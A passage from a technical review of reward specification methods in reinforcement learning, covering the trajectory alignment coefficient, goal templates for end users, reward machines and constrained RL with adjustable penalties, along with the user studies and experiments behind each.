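That perfect score does not show that the crash penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 100, driving still earns more than parking unless the car crashes on at least one trip in eleven. The score is perfect only because the ranking contained no gamble with a smaller risk. If the ranking had contained no gambles at all, a penalty of 1 would have scored as well as a penalty of a million. Anyone who uses the coefficient for a task with rare disasters should ask the stakeholder to rank some gambles as well as plain runs.

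The coefficient also counts every pair equally. Twelve runs make 66 pairs, so a reward function whose only error is ranking a crash just above a parked car scores 0.97, the same as if it had only swapped two almost identical runs. A practitioner should check which pairs disagree as well as the total.

### When shaping changes the score

Potential-based shaping does not change the best policy, so a good measure should give a reward the same score with or without shaping. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient is guaranteed to give the same score exactly when the runs in each pair share a starting state or a distribution of starting states. Shaping only subtracts the starting state's potential from the return, so two runs that start in the same state keep their order.

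In the warehouse cart example, shaping reverses the ranking of two runs that start at different junctions. A cart that starts at junction C and docks at once has a return of 10, and one that starts at A and docks on the first pass has a return of 9.80. Shaping subtracts the potential at the start, which is −1 at C and −3 at A, so the returns become 11 and 12.80, even though the runs themselves are the same.

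The proof covers infinite runs. The result also holds for runs that end in a state with zero potential, but the return of a clip that stops partway includes an extra term that depends on where it stopped. For a reward with potential-based shaping, it is simpler to calculate the coefficient without the shaping term.

### Choosing the trajectories

Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing different kinds of runs, because similar runs reveal little about a reward function. They took theirs from partly trained agents, though human demonstrations would also work. In Hungry-Thirsty, they picked four runs with fewer than 30 meals, four with 30 to 59, and four with 60 or more. The best policy averages about 96 meals.

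To test whether ranking 12 runs is enough, they scored 54 reward functions with small sets of runs and again with a set of 1,200. Over 50 repetitions, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.83 with 12 runs, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. The correlation is itself a Kendall's tau, so, ignoring ties, sets of 12 put about 91% of pairs of reward functions in the same order as the full set did, and sets of 25 put about 96%. Results also varied considerably between sets of 12, so ranking 25 runs may be worth the extra work when two reward functions have close scores.

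With an efficient sorting method, a stakeholder can rank 12 runs in roughly 30 comparisons instead of judging all 66 pairs. However, the rankings in this test came from the task metric, which is free of errors and inconsistencies. A person might need to rank more runs to get an equally stable score.

### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues then tested whether the coefficient helps people. They recruited 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all of whom had done research in the field, though only 27% had used it professionally. Each participant saw a ranking of 12 Hungry-Thirsty runs with video clips, was told that it came from a domain expert, and then chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences. Every participant made four choices under each of three conditions. In the first, they saw only the two reward functions and the ranked clips.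 In the second, they also saw each reward function's coefficient. The third added a chart of where each reward function's ranking differed from the expert's.

| | Reward only | With the score | With the score and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that picked the better reward | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Workload, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

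The differences in choices and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the score, 55% of participants did no better than guessing, while three chose correctly every time. One of those three still wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function" and predict the result. Most participants (73%) liked the version with the chart best, and two complained that the score alone gave them too little information.

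The result is weaker evidence than it seems because the "expert" ranking was the number of meals in each run, and the researchers also used meals to decide which reward function was better. The study therefore shows that the coefficient can accurately reflect a task metric, but not how it performs when a real expert is unsure or inconsistent. The times also leave out the work of producing the ranking, as the researchers acknowledge. For a single choice between two rewards, that work could easily cancel out the time saved.

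The choices were also fairly easy for the coefficient. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on one reward function ate about 30 to 52 meals per run, while agents trained on the other ate fewer than two. One pair was [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] and [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5], which differ only in the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. The first led to about 32 meals and the second to about one, because under the second an agent can collect 1.5 at every step by standing at the water. Catching such an error before training is useful, especially as many people miss it. But the study provides little evidence on whether the coefficient can separate two decent rewards, and participants did not have to write or adjust anything.

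### Tuning eight weights by hand

A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), dealt with some of these problems. In it, 11 practitioners tuned a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down on a landing pad. They set the weights for all eight of the reward's features, which included distance to the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. This time the expert was a person, one of the researchers, who had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of the pairs.

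Five participants worked without the coefficient and six with it. Both groups could see the return of every clip under their current weights, so they differed only in whether they also saw this single score. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward function. Agents trained on reward functions from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of test runs on average, compared with 20% for the other group. Participants with the coefficient also reported a lower workload, 2.81 compared with 4.07.

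The difference in landings only just reached statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.042 on a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the score does harm, would give about 0.08. The individual results are more informative than the averages:

| Final score | Participant saw the score | Runs that landed on the pad | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
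| 0.81 | Yes | 99% | 89 |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% | 55 |
| 0.68 | No | 0% | 8 |
| 0.64 | No | 99% | 86 |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.61 | No | 0% | 21 |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.41 | No | 0% | 54 |
| 0.24 | No | 0% | 79 |

Low scores reliably identified bad reward functions here. None of the three reward functions that scored below 0.5 ever produced a landing on the pad, and each had a weight with the wrong sign. One gave the lander a reward of 20 for crashing, and the other two rewarded it for moving away from the pad. Scores in the middle of the range were of very little use to participants. A reward function that scored 0.68 never worked, while one that scored 0.62 always did.

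Another limit is that the coefficient measures whether a reward function describes the right task, not whether an algorithm can learn from it. The reward function that scored 0.73 was sparse, with 1,000 for a safe landing and zero weight on everything else. It agreed well with the expert, but the agents landed on the pad in only 17% of runs. A practitioner may therefore still have to add shaping after the check.

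Participants needed a lot of work with or without the score. Those who had it changed the weights 44 times on average, and those who didn't changed them 50 times.

### Letting software use the score

The coefficient takes little computation, so software can apply it to far more reward functions than a person would try. Ma and colleagues used it to filter reward functions for Gran Turismo. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents only on the five with the highest coefficients. A second model then compared the trained agents in pairs, which gave the next round's filter ten more preferences.

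The experiment ran for four rounds, so the filter never had more than 30 preferences. Ma and colleagues later pooled 400 preferences from all their runs and found that the coefficient needed about 100 to predict, comfortably above chance, which of two reward functions would produce the better agent. They concluded that the filter had probably not helped much. The finding that 12 runs were enough in Hungry-Thirsty is compatible with this, because it concerned whether a small set gives the same score as a large one. The Gran Turismo result is more relevant to practitioners, who care more about whether the score predicts the trained behaviour.

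A computer can also search for the weights that give the highest score. The coefficient itself is awkward to optimise, because it stays constant as the weights change and then jumps when two runs swap places. Muslimani and colleagues smooth out the jumps with a version they call Soft-TAC, which is the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. When α is very large, each pair counts as either 1 or −1, and the average equals the original coefficient if there are no ties.

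Because tanh flattens out, a pair that the current weights get badly wrong has almost no influence on the next adjustment. This protects the result against mistaken labels, but it also means that a correct label has almost no influence if the current weights strongly contradict it. Muslimani and colleagues prove that random errors leave the best solution unchanged under certain conditions, including that α approaches infinity and that some available reward function fits every correct label. The experiments, however, used α = 1.

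Using the 148 labelled pairs from Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC found weights that led to landings on the pad in 70% of runs. The usual method for learning from comparisons reached 50%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Soft-TAC did about as well as the participants who had seen the score, without anyone adjusting weights by hand. The reward function that comes with Lunar Lander reached 100%. In two other simulated tasks, Soft-TAC trained neural networks instead of weighting given features, and the results were again well below those of the standard rewards. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, the average return was about 1,011, compared with 2,540 for the standard reward.

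The method was more successful in Gran Turismo, where the researchers already had good features and learned only one or two weights at a time. From 118 comparisons, it produced one reward function for aggressive driving and another for timid driving. The timid version had no reward for overtaking and nearly five times the default collision penalty, and its cars collided less and finished further back. The evaluation of EARS, a method for learning a reward from imagined outcomes, also uses the coefficient.

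Hand tuning and Soft-TAC, when used to set weights, both depend on someone having chosen the right features. If no choice of weights puts a pair of runs in the right order, a feature may be missing, and the practitioner should ask the stakeholder what she saw in the two clips.

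## Goal templates for people who do not program

Goal templates are for stakeholders who will never write a reward function. The user picks the conditions she wants from a menu, and software turns them into rewards. Checking a reward function by ranking runs, by contrast, helps practitioners who have already written one.

### Blocks in place of numbers

In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of template on a simulated household robot. The robot can move between a kitchen, a bedroom, a playroom and a porch, and can carry toys, mail and coffee. Users program it by dragging blocks together on a screen, much as children do in the teaching language Scratch.

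The two versions, Full-MDP and Goal-MDP, are named after the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. In Full-MDP, the user lists the goals, the states the robot should check and the actions it may try. In Goal-MDP, the user gives only the goals, and the software includes every possible state and action.

To have the robot move a toy from the kitchen to the playroom, a Goal-MDP user writes one goal with two conditions joined by "and": the robot is in the playroom, and there is a toy in the room. In Full-MDP, the user must also add four actions (going to each of the two rooms, picking up the toy and putting it down) and four things to check, such as whether the robot's hands are empty. The goal includes the robot's position because the robot senses only the room it is in and remembers nothing from earlier steps.

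Users give each goal a low, medium or high priority, and the software assigns a reward of 1, 3 or 5 to every state in which that goal holds, without showing users the number. Ayalew and colleagues chose this design because Booth and colleagues had found that even experts struggle to set numerical rewards. The software then calculates the best policy with a discount factor of 0.92. This took about 0.05 seconds for a typical Goal-MDP program, because the house is small and the software already knows what each action does. It would take much longer for a robot with more to sense and more ways to act, because the software considers every state and action.

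### How 409 people did

The researchers recruited 409 adults online and randomly assigned each to one of four programming methods and three of ten household tasks. The methods were Full-MDP, Goal-MDP, and two conventional baselines, sequential programming and trigger-action programming. In sequential programming, users list steps in order, with loops and conditions. In trigger-action programming, they write if-then rules like those in smart-home apps.

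The tasks included delivering coffee to a person in an unknown room, clearing a varying number of toys out of the kitchen, and leaving any room that a person enters. About a third of the participants had some programming experience, and 7.6% had some experience with reinforcement learning. For tasks with a random starting point, a program counted as correct only if it worked in all five test runs.

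| | Sequential | Trigger-action | Full-MDP | Goal-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 72% | 68% | 51% | 60% |
| Minutes per task | 4.8 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Blocks per program | 6.2 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| Ease of task (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.42 | 3.08 | 3.45 |
| Confidence in the program (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.31 | 3.63 | 4.05 |
| System usability (0 to 100) | 67.9 | 68.9 | 54.5 | 61.6 |

Full-MDP came last or tied for last on every measure except program length. Of the 53 people who submitted an incorrect Full-MDP program, 26 left out a state or action that the robot needed. Goal-MDP removes that source of error, and its programs were less than half as long as those of any other method, but writing times did not differ significantly between the methods.

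Ayalew and colleagues describe Goal-MDP as similar to the two baselines, sequential programming and trigger-action programming. That is fair for usability, where the differences were not significant, but it overstates how well Goal-MDP did on correctness. Goal-MDP users were significantly less likely to write a correct program than users of sequential programming, by 12 percentage points (p = 0.010). The 8-point gap between Goal-MDP and trigger-action programming was not significant.

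According to the paper's discussion, Goal-MDP also beat both baselines on tasks with many possible arrangements, such as finding a toy that may be in any room. But in the results section, its advantage is significant only over trigger-action programming, and in the *Supplementary Material*, the methods do not differ significantly on the toy task. Stating a goal is plausibly easier than writing instructions for every room, but this study is weak evidence for that.

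Fifty people submitted an incorrect Goal-MDP program. Twenty-three overlooked a situation that could arise, for instance by telling the robot to move the coffee in a task where it might find mail instead. Ten misunderstood what the robot can sense. To get all the mail off the porch, the user has to write something like "I am on the porch and there is no mail in the room", which sends the robot back to look. Goal-MDP users did significantly worse than both baseline groups on this task.

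Another 17 had listed the steps of the task as separate goals. This is a natural way to explain a job to a person, but here the robot gets a reward for each goal. Suppose a user gives "holding the mail" high priority, because it comes first, and "the mail is in the kitchen" medium priority. The robot receives a reward of 5 at every time step while it holds the mail and would lose that reward by putting the mail down, so it never does. People can therefore still mistakenly reward an intermediate step as if it were the final goal, even if they never see a number.

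### What the priority levels hide

According to the study's tutorial, a robot that cannot satisfy two goals at once will choose the one with the higher priority. Rewards of 1, 3 and 5 do not guarantee this. If each goal gives its reward only once, when the robot achieves it, two medium goals are worth 6 together and one high goal is worth 5. A robot that has to choose between them will therefore pursue the two medium goals if they are about as close as the high one.

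Distance matters too, because of the discount factor. If a high goal is d steps further away than a medium one, the robot prefers the medium goal when

5 × 0.92^d < 3

which is true when d is greater than about 6.1. At six extra steps the high goal is still worth 3.03, and at seven it is worth 2.79. A low goal beats a high one that is 20 steps further away.

When the robot has time for both goals, the priorities are supposed to settle the order. In one tutorial exercise, the robot should bring in the coffee before the mail so that the coffee does not get cold. Both are on the porch and both go to the kitchen, so the two errands are equally long and the coffee goes first. But suppose the mail takes three steps and the coffee five, whichever the robot does first. Then the two orders earn

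coffee first: 5 × 0.92⁵ + 3 × 0.92⁸ ≈ 4.84

mail first: 3 × 0.92³ + 5 × 0.92⁸ ≈ 4.90

and the coffee gets cold.

In the actual system, the robot collects a reward at every step it spends in a goal state. If the robot has to settle on one goal, the six-step limit still applies, because a goal that holds forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.92), or 12.5, times its reward, and the ratio between high and medium stays the same. Gaps of seven steps may be rare in a four-room house where "go to the kitchen" is a single action, but they would be common if the same template were used in a hospital or warehouse.

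Users can also make mistakes by not using the priority levels to rank their goals. In one task, the robot should stay in the kitchen but leave whenever a person comes in. If avoiding the person has high priority and being in the kitchen has medium priority, leaving earns 5 per step and staying earns 3. If both have the same priority, leaving and staying earn the same, so the reward doesn't favor leaving. Of the 50 people who wrote an incorrect Goal-MDP program, 15 had not set a clear order of priority.

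Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) report in *Tiered Reward* that putting rewards in the right order is not always enough. For a small textbook grid, they drew 1,000 random reward functions that correctly ranked the goal above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava. With 90.5% of them, some other policy beat the reward-maximizing policy at either reaching the goal quickly and reliably or avoiding the lava, and did at least as well at the other. One example was −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. This penalizes ordinary squares almost as heavily as lava, so the robot has little reason to avoid the lava.

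Zhou and colleagues prove that much wider gaps prevent this. They sort states into tiers, make all rewards zero or negative, and require each tier's reward to be more than 1/(1 − γ) times as bad as the reward of the tier above. At a discount factor of 0.92 the multiplier is 12.5, so four tiers could have rewards of 0, −1, −13 and −163. The rule requires no knowledge of how the environment behaves, which makes it attractive for a template.

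It does not fit household priorities directly, because each state belongs to one tier, while a robot can satisfy several goals at once. Three goals can be met or unmet in eight combinations. If each combination had its own tier, the worst tier would need a reward of almost −4 million, and software that clips rewards would not preserve that value.

A smaller change would be to use 1, 7 and 49. If each goal gives its reward only once, a high goal then outweighs three medium goals that are ten steps closer. Whoever builds the template still has to know roughly how many goals users will set and how far apart they are. The software could also warn users about conflicts, since it solves these small problems almost instantly. The earlier *Supporting End Users in Defining Reinforcement-Learning Problems for Human-Robot Interactions (Extended Abstract)* proposed automatic suggestions and a chance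 to revise the problem after training. Ayalew and colleagues want users to be able to add rewards on the spot and watch the robot's plan change.

### Are goals easier than numbers?

Ayalew and colleagues assumed that numbers would overwhelm users, but none of their four groups had to write any. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this assumption on three simple tasks: a robot that moves a suitcase, a robot that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that picks up a passenger and has to recharge its battery. Each participant watched a video of the desired behaviour and then specified it in two ways, in varying order.

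To give a goal, participants chose which of six or seven listed facts should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in room B". To give a reward, they filled in a table with a score for each combination of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers checked the goals against a correct list. For the rewards, they calculated the best policy and compared its behaviour with the video.

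| | Answers per method | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study: 15 people, three tasks | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Clearer videos: 5 people, three tasks | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts only: 15 people, one task | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour: 15 people, three tasks | 45 | 93% | 91% |

In the main study, people were much better at writing rewards than goals. The most common mistake with goals was to include a fact that was true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase. All the facts in a goal have to be true at the end, so a goal that has the suitcase both in the robot's hand and on the floor is impossible to achieve. Including such a step in a reward table isn't a problem, because the table can give points both for picking up the suitcase and for putting it down.

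The difference disappeared when Rani and colleagues made new videos that showed when a fact stopped being true, and also when participants scored facts alone instead of combinations of facts and actions. Each of these follow-ups produced only 15 answers per method, which is too few to show that goals and rewards are equally easy. In the last test, other participants saw a goal or a reward table and picked the matching video from three. Nearly all chose correctly.

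Participants still strongly preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found them easier to specify. Goals took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for rewards, and participants rated their mental demand at 9.4 out of 20, compared with 12.7 for rewards. They also seem to have thought they did better with goals, rating their performance at 14.2 compared with 10.2, although they were right less than half as often as with rewards.

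Developers should be careful about judging goal-template tools by how easy people find them. *MyoInteract* (2026) lets designers set up reinforcement learning tasks with forms and sliders. In a trial, 12 people, eight of them new to reinforcement learning, found the set-up fairly easy, with average ratings of 3.58 for ease and 2.33 for difficulty. These ratings are encouraging, but they do not show that the tasks matched what the designers intended.

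### Too much detail and too little

Rani and colleagues also examined whether people specified too much or too little. They call a specification underspecified if the desired behaviour is optimal under it but so is some other behaviour. It is overspecified if it produces only the desired behaviour but a shorter specification would have done the same. They expected people to underspecify, but overspecification was more common. In the main study, 36% of all reward tables were correct but overspecified, 9% were correct but underspecified, and only 2% were minimal, meaning correct and neither overspecified nor underspecified. Of the goal specifications, 13% were overspecified and 4% were minimal.

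Underspecified reward tables make the comparison slightly unfair to goals. By the paper's definition, a table of zeros correctly specifies any behaviour, because every policy then earns the same reward, but an incomplete goal counted as an error. Without the underspecified tables, the share of correct rewards falls from 47% to 38%, which is still about twice the share for goals.

Specifying too much detail is safer than specifying too little. Extra detail may stop the robot from finding a better route, while missing detail allows behaviour nobody wanted. But scoring an intermediate step can be harmless in one fixed scene and could encourage the robot to linger at that step in another.

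### What each study asked people to supply

Ayalew and colleagues favour goals, while Rani and colleagues found that people could manage rewards, but much of this apparent conflict comes from what each study asked participants to provide. Full-MDP users failed mostly because they had to list every relevant state and action. Rani and colleagues gave a complete list of both to their participants, who only had to fill in scores. Full-MDP's poor results are evidence against asking people to describe the robot's world, but we can learn little from them about whether people can handle numbers.

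The two studies also presented goals differently. Ayalew and colleagues told participants in words what the robot should achieve, while Rani and colleagues showed theirs a video and left them to work out which parts mattered. That probably made the task harder, because a video shows every step with equal prominence. The jump from 18% to 73% with clearer videos supports this explanation, though only five people took part in that follow-up.

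These tasks were an easy test of the scores. Nothing happened by chance and the robot could not get stuck in a loop, so people were unlikely to make the mistake behind most of the experts' invalid rewards in Hungry-Thirsty, which was rewarding a mildly good state indefinitely. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Most people seem able to write a table of scores for a short task with a fixed list of facts, but there is no comparable evidence for a household robot that keeps running.

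In both studies, people described a procedure when the interface required an outcome. A template that accepts a sequence of steps would suit them better.

### Reward machines for tasks with an order

A reward machine is such a template. It divides a task into stages and lists the events that move the robot from one stage to the next, with a reward for each move. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, illustrate the idea with a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations on the way. The same pattern works for "fetch coffee, then deliver it to the playroom, and never enter the bedroom":

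| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee not fetched | Robot picks up the coffee | Coffee fetched | 0 |
| Coffee not fetched | Robot enters the bedroom | Failed, run ends | 0 |
| Coffee fetched | Robot puts the coffee down in the playroom | Delivered, run ends | 1 |
| Coffee fetched | Robot enters the bedroom | Failed, run ends | 0 |

If none of these events happens, the stage stays the same and the reward is 0. The steps are in order and only the last one gives a reward, so the robot gains nothing by holding on to the coffee.

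The stages also record what the robot has already done. When the robot puts the coffee down in the playroom, its surroundings don't show whether it came through the bedroom, so a reward function that depends only on the current state and action can't distinguish the two cases. A reward machine can, because it would have ended the run when the robot reached the bedroom. The policy has to consider the current stage as well as the robot's surroundings, but ordinary learning algorithms can handle that.

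Writing down the stages can speed up learning too. If the robot wanders into the playroom before it has found any coffee, the algorithm can work out the reward the same move would have earned in the later stage, when the robot has the coffee. It can therefore start learning the way to the playroom early. Toro Icarte and colleagues also show how software can derive potential-based shaping from the stages, so the user does not have to supply a potential.

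### What a template cannot express

A reward machine has a fixed number of stages, so it cannot keep an unlimited count. It can handle three pieces of mail by having a stage for each, but it cannot represent "return as many cups as you took" if there is no upper limit. A list of events also cannot specify how smoothly the robot should move or how many seconds of delay are acceptable to avoid spilling one drop. Toro Icarte and colleagues allow each stage to have a full reward function, which could cover such things, but someone has to write that function.

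Every event also needs a detector. A programmer usually has to write code that uses the robot's sensors to detect when the robot has picked up the coffee or entered the bedroom. If nobody has built a detector for spilled coffee, the user cannot forbid spilling.

Recent work tries to automate both parts. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to turn a plain-language task description into a reward machine. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) do the same with a language model and use a second model that can interpret images to detect the events. They report higher success rates in three simulated settings than earlier methods that reward a robot by having such a model judge images.

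The image model makes mistakes, and one false detection can put the machine in the wrong stage. The software therefore keeps a probability for each stage instead of committing to one. It also uses the order of events. If a drawer has to be unlocked before it opens, a mistaken "drawer open" detection cannot complete the task while the drawer is still locked. Someone has to provide correct labels for a sample of runs to estimate how often the image model is wrong. The user still has to check that the stages match what she meant.

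Even with perfect detectors, "never enter the bedroom" does not guarantee that the robot will stay out. In the coffee example, a robot that enters the bedroom loses its chance of earning 1 but receives no other penalty. Suppose a short route to the playroom carries a 10% risk of straying into the bedroom, and a safe route takes two steps longer. With a discount factor of 0.92, the safe route is worth 0.92², or about 0.85, times as much as the short route would be without the risk. With the risk, the short route is worth 0.9 times as much, so the robot takes it. If the only way to the coffee leads through the bedroom, the robot earns 0 whatever it does, so the reward gives it no incentive to stay out. The designer can add a penalty for entering the bedroom, but then has to decide how large it should be.

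## Stating requirements as limits instead of weights

A household may not know how large a penalty its robot should get for entering the bedroom, but it can probably say how often it would accept this. Constrained reinforcement learning lets people state such a limit, and the software finds the penalty. Most research on the method concerns safety, especially keeping a system within its limits while it is still learning. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) proposed the method as an easier way to specify behaviour. They did the work at the video-game company Ubisoft, with computer-controlled characters that have to reach a place and behave acceptably on the way.

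### Searching for weights

Suppose a game designer wants a character to avoid five behaviours and has five candidate penalties for each. That makes 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations, and each takes a full training run to test. The designer also can't use a penalty to specify how much of a behaviour is tolerable. With a penalty of 0.5 for standing in lava, the character might stand in lava 1% of the time or 20% of the time, and the designer finds out only after training.

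Roy and colleagues ran smaller searches of this kind. Their character had to cross an arena to a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. They tried seven penalties per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on each combination.

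| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did well on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

### Limits that a designer can read

In the constrained version of the problem, the system has to

maximise J(task) subject to J(k) ≤ d(k) for every unwanted behaviour k

J(task) is the average return on the main task, J(k) is the average total cost of behaviour k, and d(k) is the limit on that cost.

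If a cost can be any number, its limit may be as hard to choose as a weight. In one earlier study, the researchers first had to train a system without limits to see the range of its costs. Roy and colleagues use only yes-or-no costs, which are 1 on steps where the character shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is then the share of time the character shows the behaviour, so a limit of 0.01 on standing in lava allows it at most 1% of the time.

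Yes-or-no costs are also easy to reverse. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer replaces the cost with one minus the cost. Turning a penalty into a bonus is riskier, because a bonus on every step can encourage the agent to prolong the run, as it did with the warehouse cart.

### How the penalty adjusts itself

The software still turns each limit into a penalty, but it changes the penalty during training. This adjustable penalty is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ (lambda). At each step, the system trains on the reward

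r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ − …

where r is the main reward and each c is a yes-or-no cost. Every so often, the software measures how common each behaviour has been and updates its multiplier:

new λ = λ + η × (measured rate − limit), or 0 if that is negative

The step size η (eta) sets how fast the multiplier changes. Suppose the limit on lava is 1% of steps, the multiplier λ is 2, η is 10, and the character stood in lava on 120 of the last 2,000 steps, or 6%. The new multiplier is 2 + 10 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 2.5, so each step in lava now carries a penalty of 2.5. If the character cuts its time in lava to 0.2%, the next update gives 2.5 + 10 × (0.002 − 0.01) = 2.42. The multiplier falls more slowly than it can rise because the rate can be far above a 1% limit but never more than one percentage point below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty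 for breaking the limit.

Reusing the final multiplier as a fixed weight next time can fail. Suppose the character can take a bold route, which returns 10 and puts it in lava 4% of the time, or a cautious one, which returns 6 and avoids lava. With a fixed penalty below 1 per percentage point, the bold route scores higher but breaks the 1% limit. With a penalty above 1, the cautious route scores higher. If both routes take equally long, the best policy within the limit takes the bold route on one run in four, for an average return of 7. A penalty of exactly 1 gives every mixture of the two routes the same score, so it doesn't single out the best one.

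This example is consistent with the theory. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that adjusting multipliers leads to the best policy given unlimited data, but this guarantee applies to the whole procedure, not to training on the final weights alone. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that no fixed penalty produces the constrained solution to another small problem.

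### Keeping the main task from being neglected

While the system cannot meet a limit, the multiplier keeps rising, and very large penalties make training unstable. Roy and colleagues therefore turn the multipliers into shares of a fixed total. Each limit k has an adjustable number z(k), and its multiplier is

λ(k) = exp(z(k)) / (exp(a) + exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K)))

Here K is the number of limits and a is a constant. The main task gets the remaining share. In a test of this method, the character was first forbidden to touch the ground at all, which was impossible, and a feasible rule replaced that one after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the penalty grew without end and performance collapsed, while training remained stable with shares.

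The main task's share can become very small, though. With five limits, a = 0 and every z = 3, it is 1/(1 + 5e³), or about 1%, so the character has almost no incentive to head for the goal.

To solve this, the researchers make success a requirement too, such as reaching the goal in at least 99% of runs. Success has its own multiplier, which rises while the character keeps failing. Because success is a sparse signal, they also use that multiplier to strengthen the main reward, which includes a small bonus for getting closer to the goal. The weight on the main reward is the larger of its leftover share and the success multiplier. In the example above, if the success requirement also has a z of 3, this weight rises from about 1% to 17%. Roy and colleagues call this a bootstrap constraint. Once the character meets all its requirements, the leftover share can grow again and training can concentrate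 on raising the return.

### Results in two game worlds

Roy and colleagues tested the method in the arena and in a much larger open world with buildings, mountains and 50 pads that throw the character into the air. These were the limits:

| Requirement | Arena | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Time not looking at the marker | At most 10% | At most 10% |
| Time off the ground | At most 40% | At most 40% |
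| Time in lava | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
| Time below minimum energy | At most 1% | At most 1% |
| Time above the speed limit | At most 1% | No limit |
| Runs that reach the goal | At least 99% | At least 80% |

In the arena, agents given any one of the five behavioural limits learned to meet it and solve the task within 3 million steps. An agent given all five limits but no success requirement kept to them but failed the task entirely. Adding the success requirement let it do both within 10 million steps, and it learned much faster with the bootstrap version. In the open world, the agent needed up to 50 million steps to solve the task within its four limits.

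The 343 hand-weighted runs took about a billion steps in total, and none produced a good policy for three requirements. However, the comparison is biased toward limits, because each hand-weighted agent trained for only 3 million steps, while the agent with five limits trained for 10 million. Some of the weights might have worked with more training, and a practitioner would probably use a better search method than trying every combination.

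In his thesis, Roy acknowledges that adjusting the multipliers makes each training run longer, but says that this takes fewer resources than repeatedly redesigning a reward. He recommends limits as the default way to specify rewards.

### Limits for a robot and a self-driving car

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues at Sony (2025) removed the main reward altogether and trained a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up using only limits. Some limits applied throughout the run, such as never letting the body touch the floor. Others applied only at the end, such as having every hip joint within 0.001 radians of its target, which left the robot free to learn its own way of getting up.

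Five hand-written reward functions failed on this task in simulation, while a policy trained with just the limits on final pose and falling succeeded. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that every reward function would fail. A policy trained with all the limits then stood the real robot up from all 19 starting poses they tried, without further training. With this policy, the body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time in simulation, though the limit was zero. The researchers expect the method to work poorly for tasks such as walking as fast as possible, because those need something to maximise.

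*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies yes-or-no costs to a model that plans a car's path from camera images. It sets a target of 99% for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. The table shows results on difficult real-world scenes. The tuned weights put 80% of the weight on staying on the drivable area, where the original model was weakest.

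| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Route progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Tuned weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Limits | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Limits gave the best overall score but slower progress. However, the researchers tried only two sets of weights, and the car missed all three targets on these test scenes. On a second set of synthetic scenes, it stayed on the drivable area only 83% of the time. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, though they add that penalties have the same weakness.

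The driving study also found that the learning algorithm can keep a multiplier from having its intended effect. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same scene and rescales their scores by how much they vary. If the software adds up the weighted rewards and costs before rescaling, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the others. In one such run, the car missed the drivable-area target even though the multiplier for that limit was close to its maximum. Girgis and colleagues got better results by rescaling each reward and cost separately before applying the multipliers.

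### What can still go wrong

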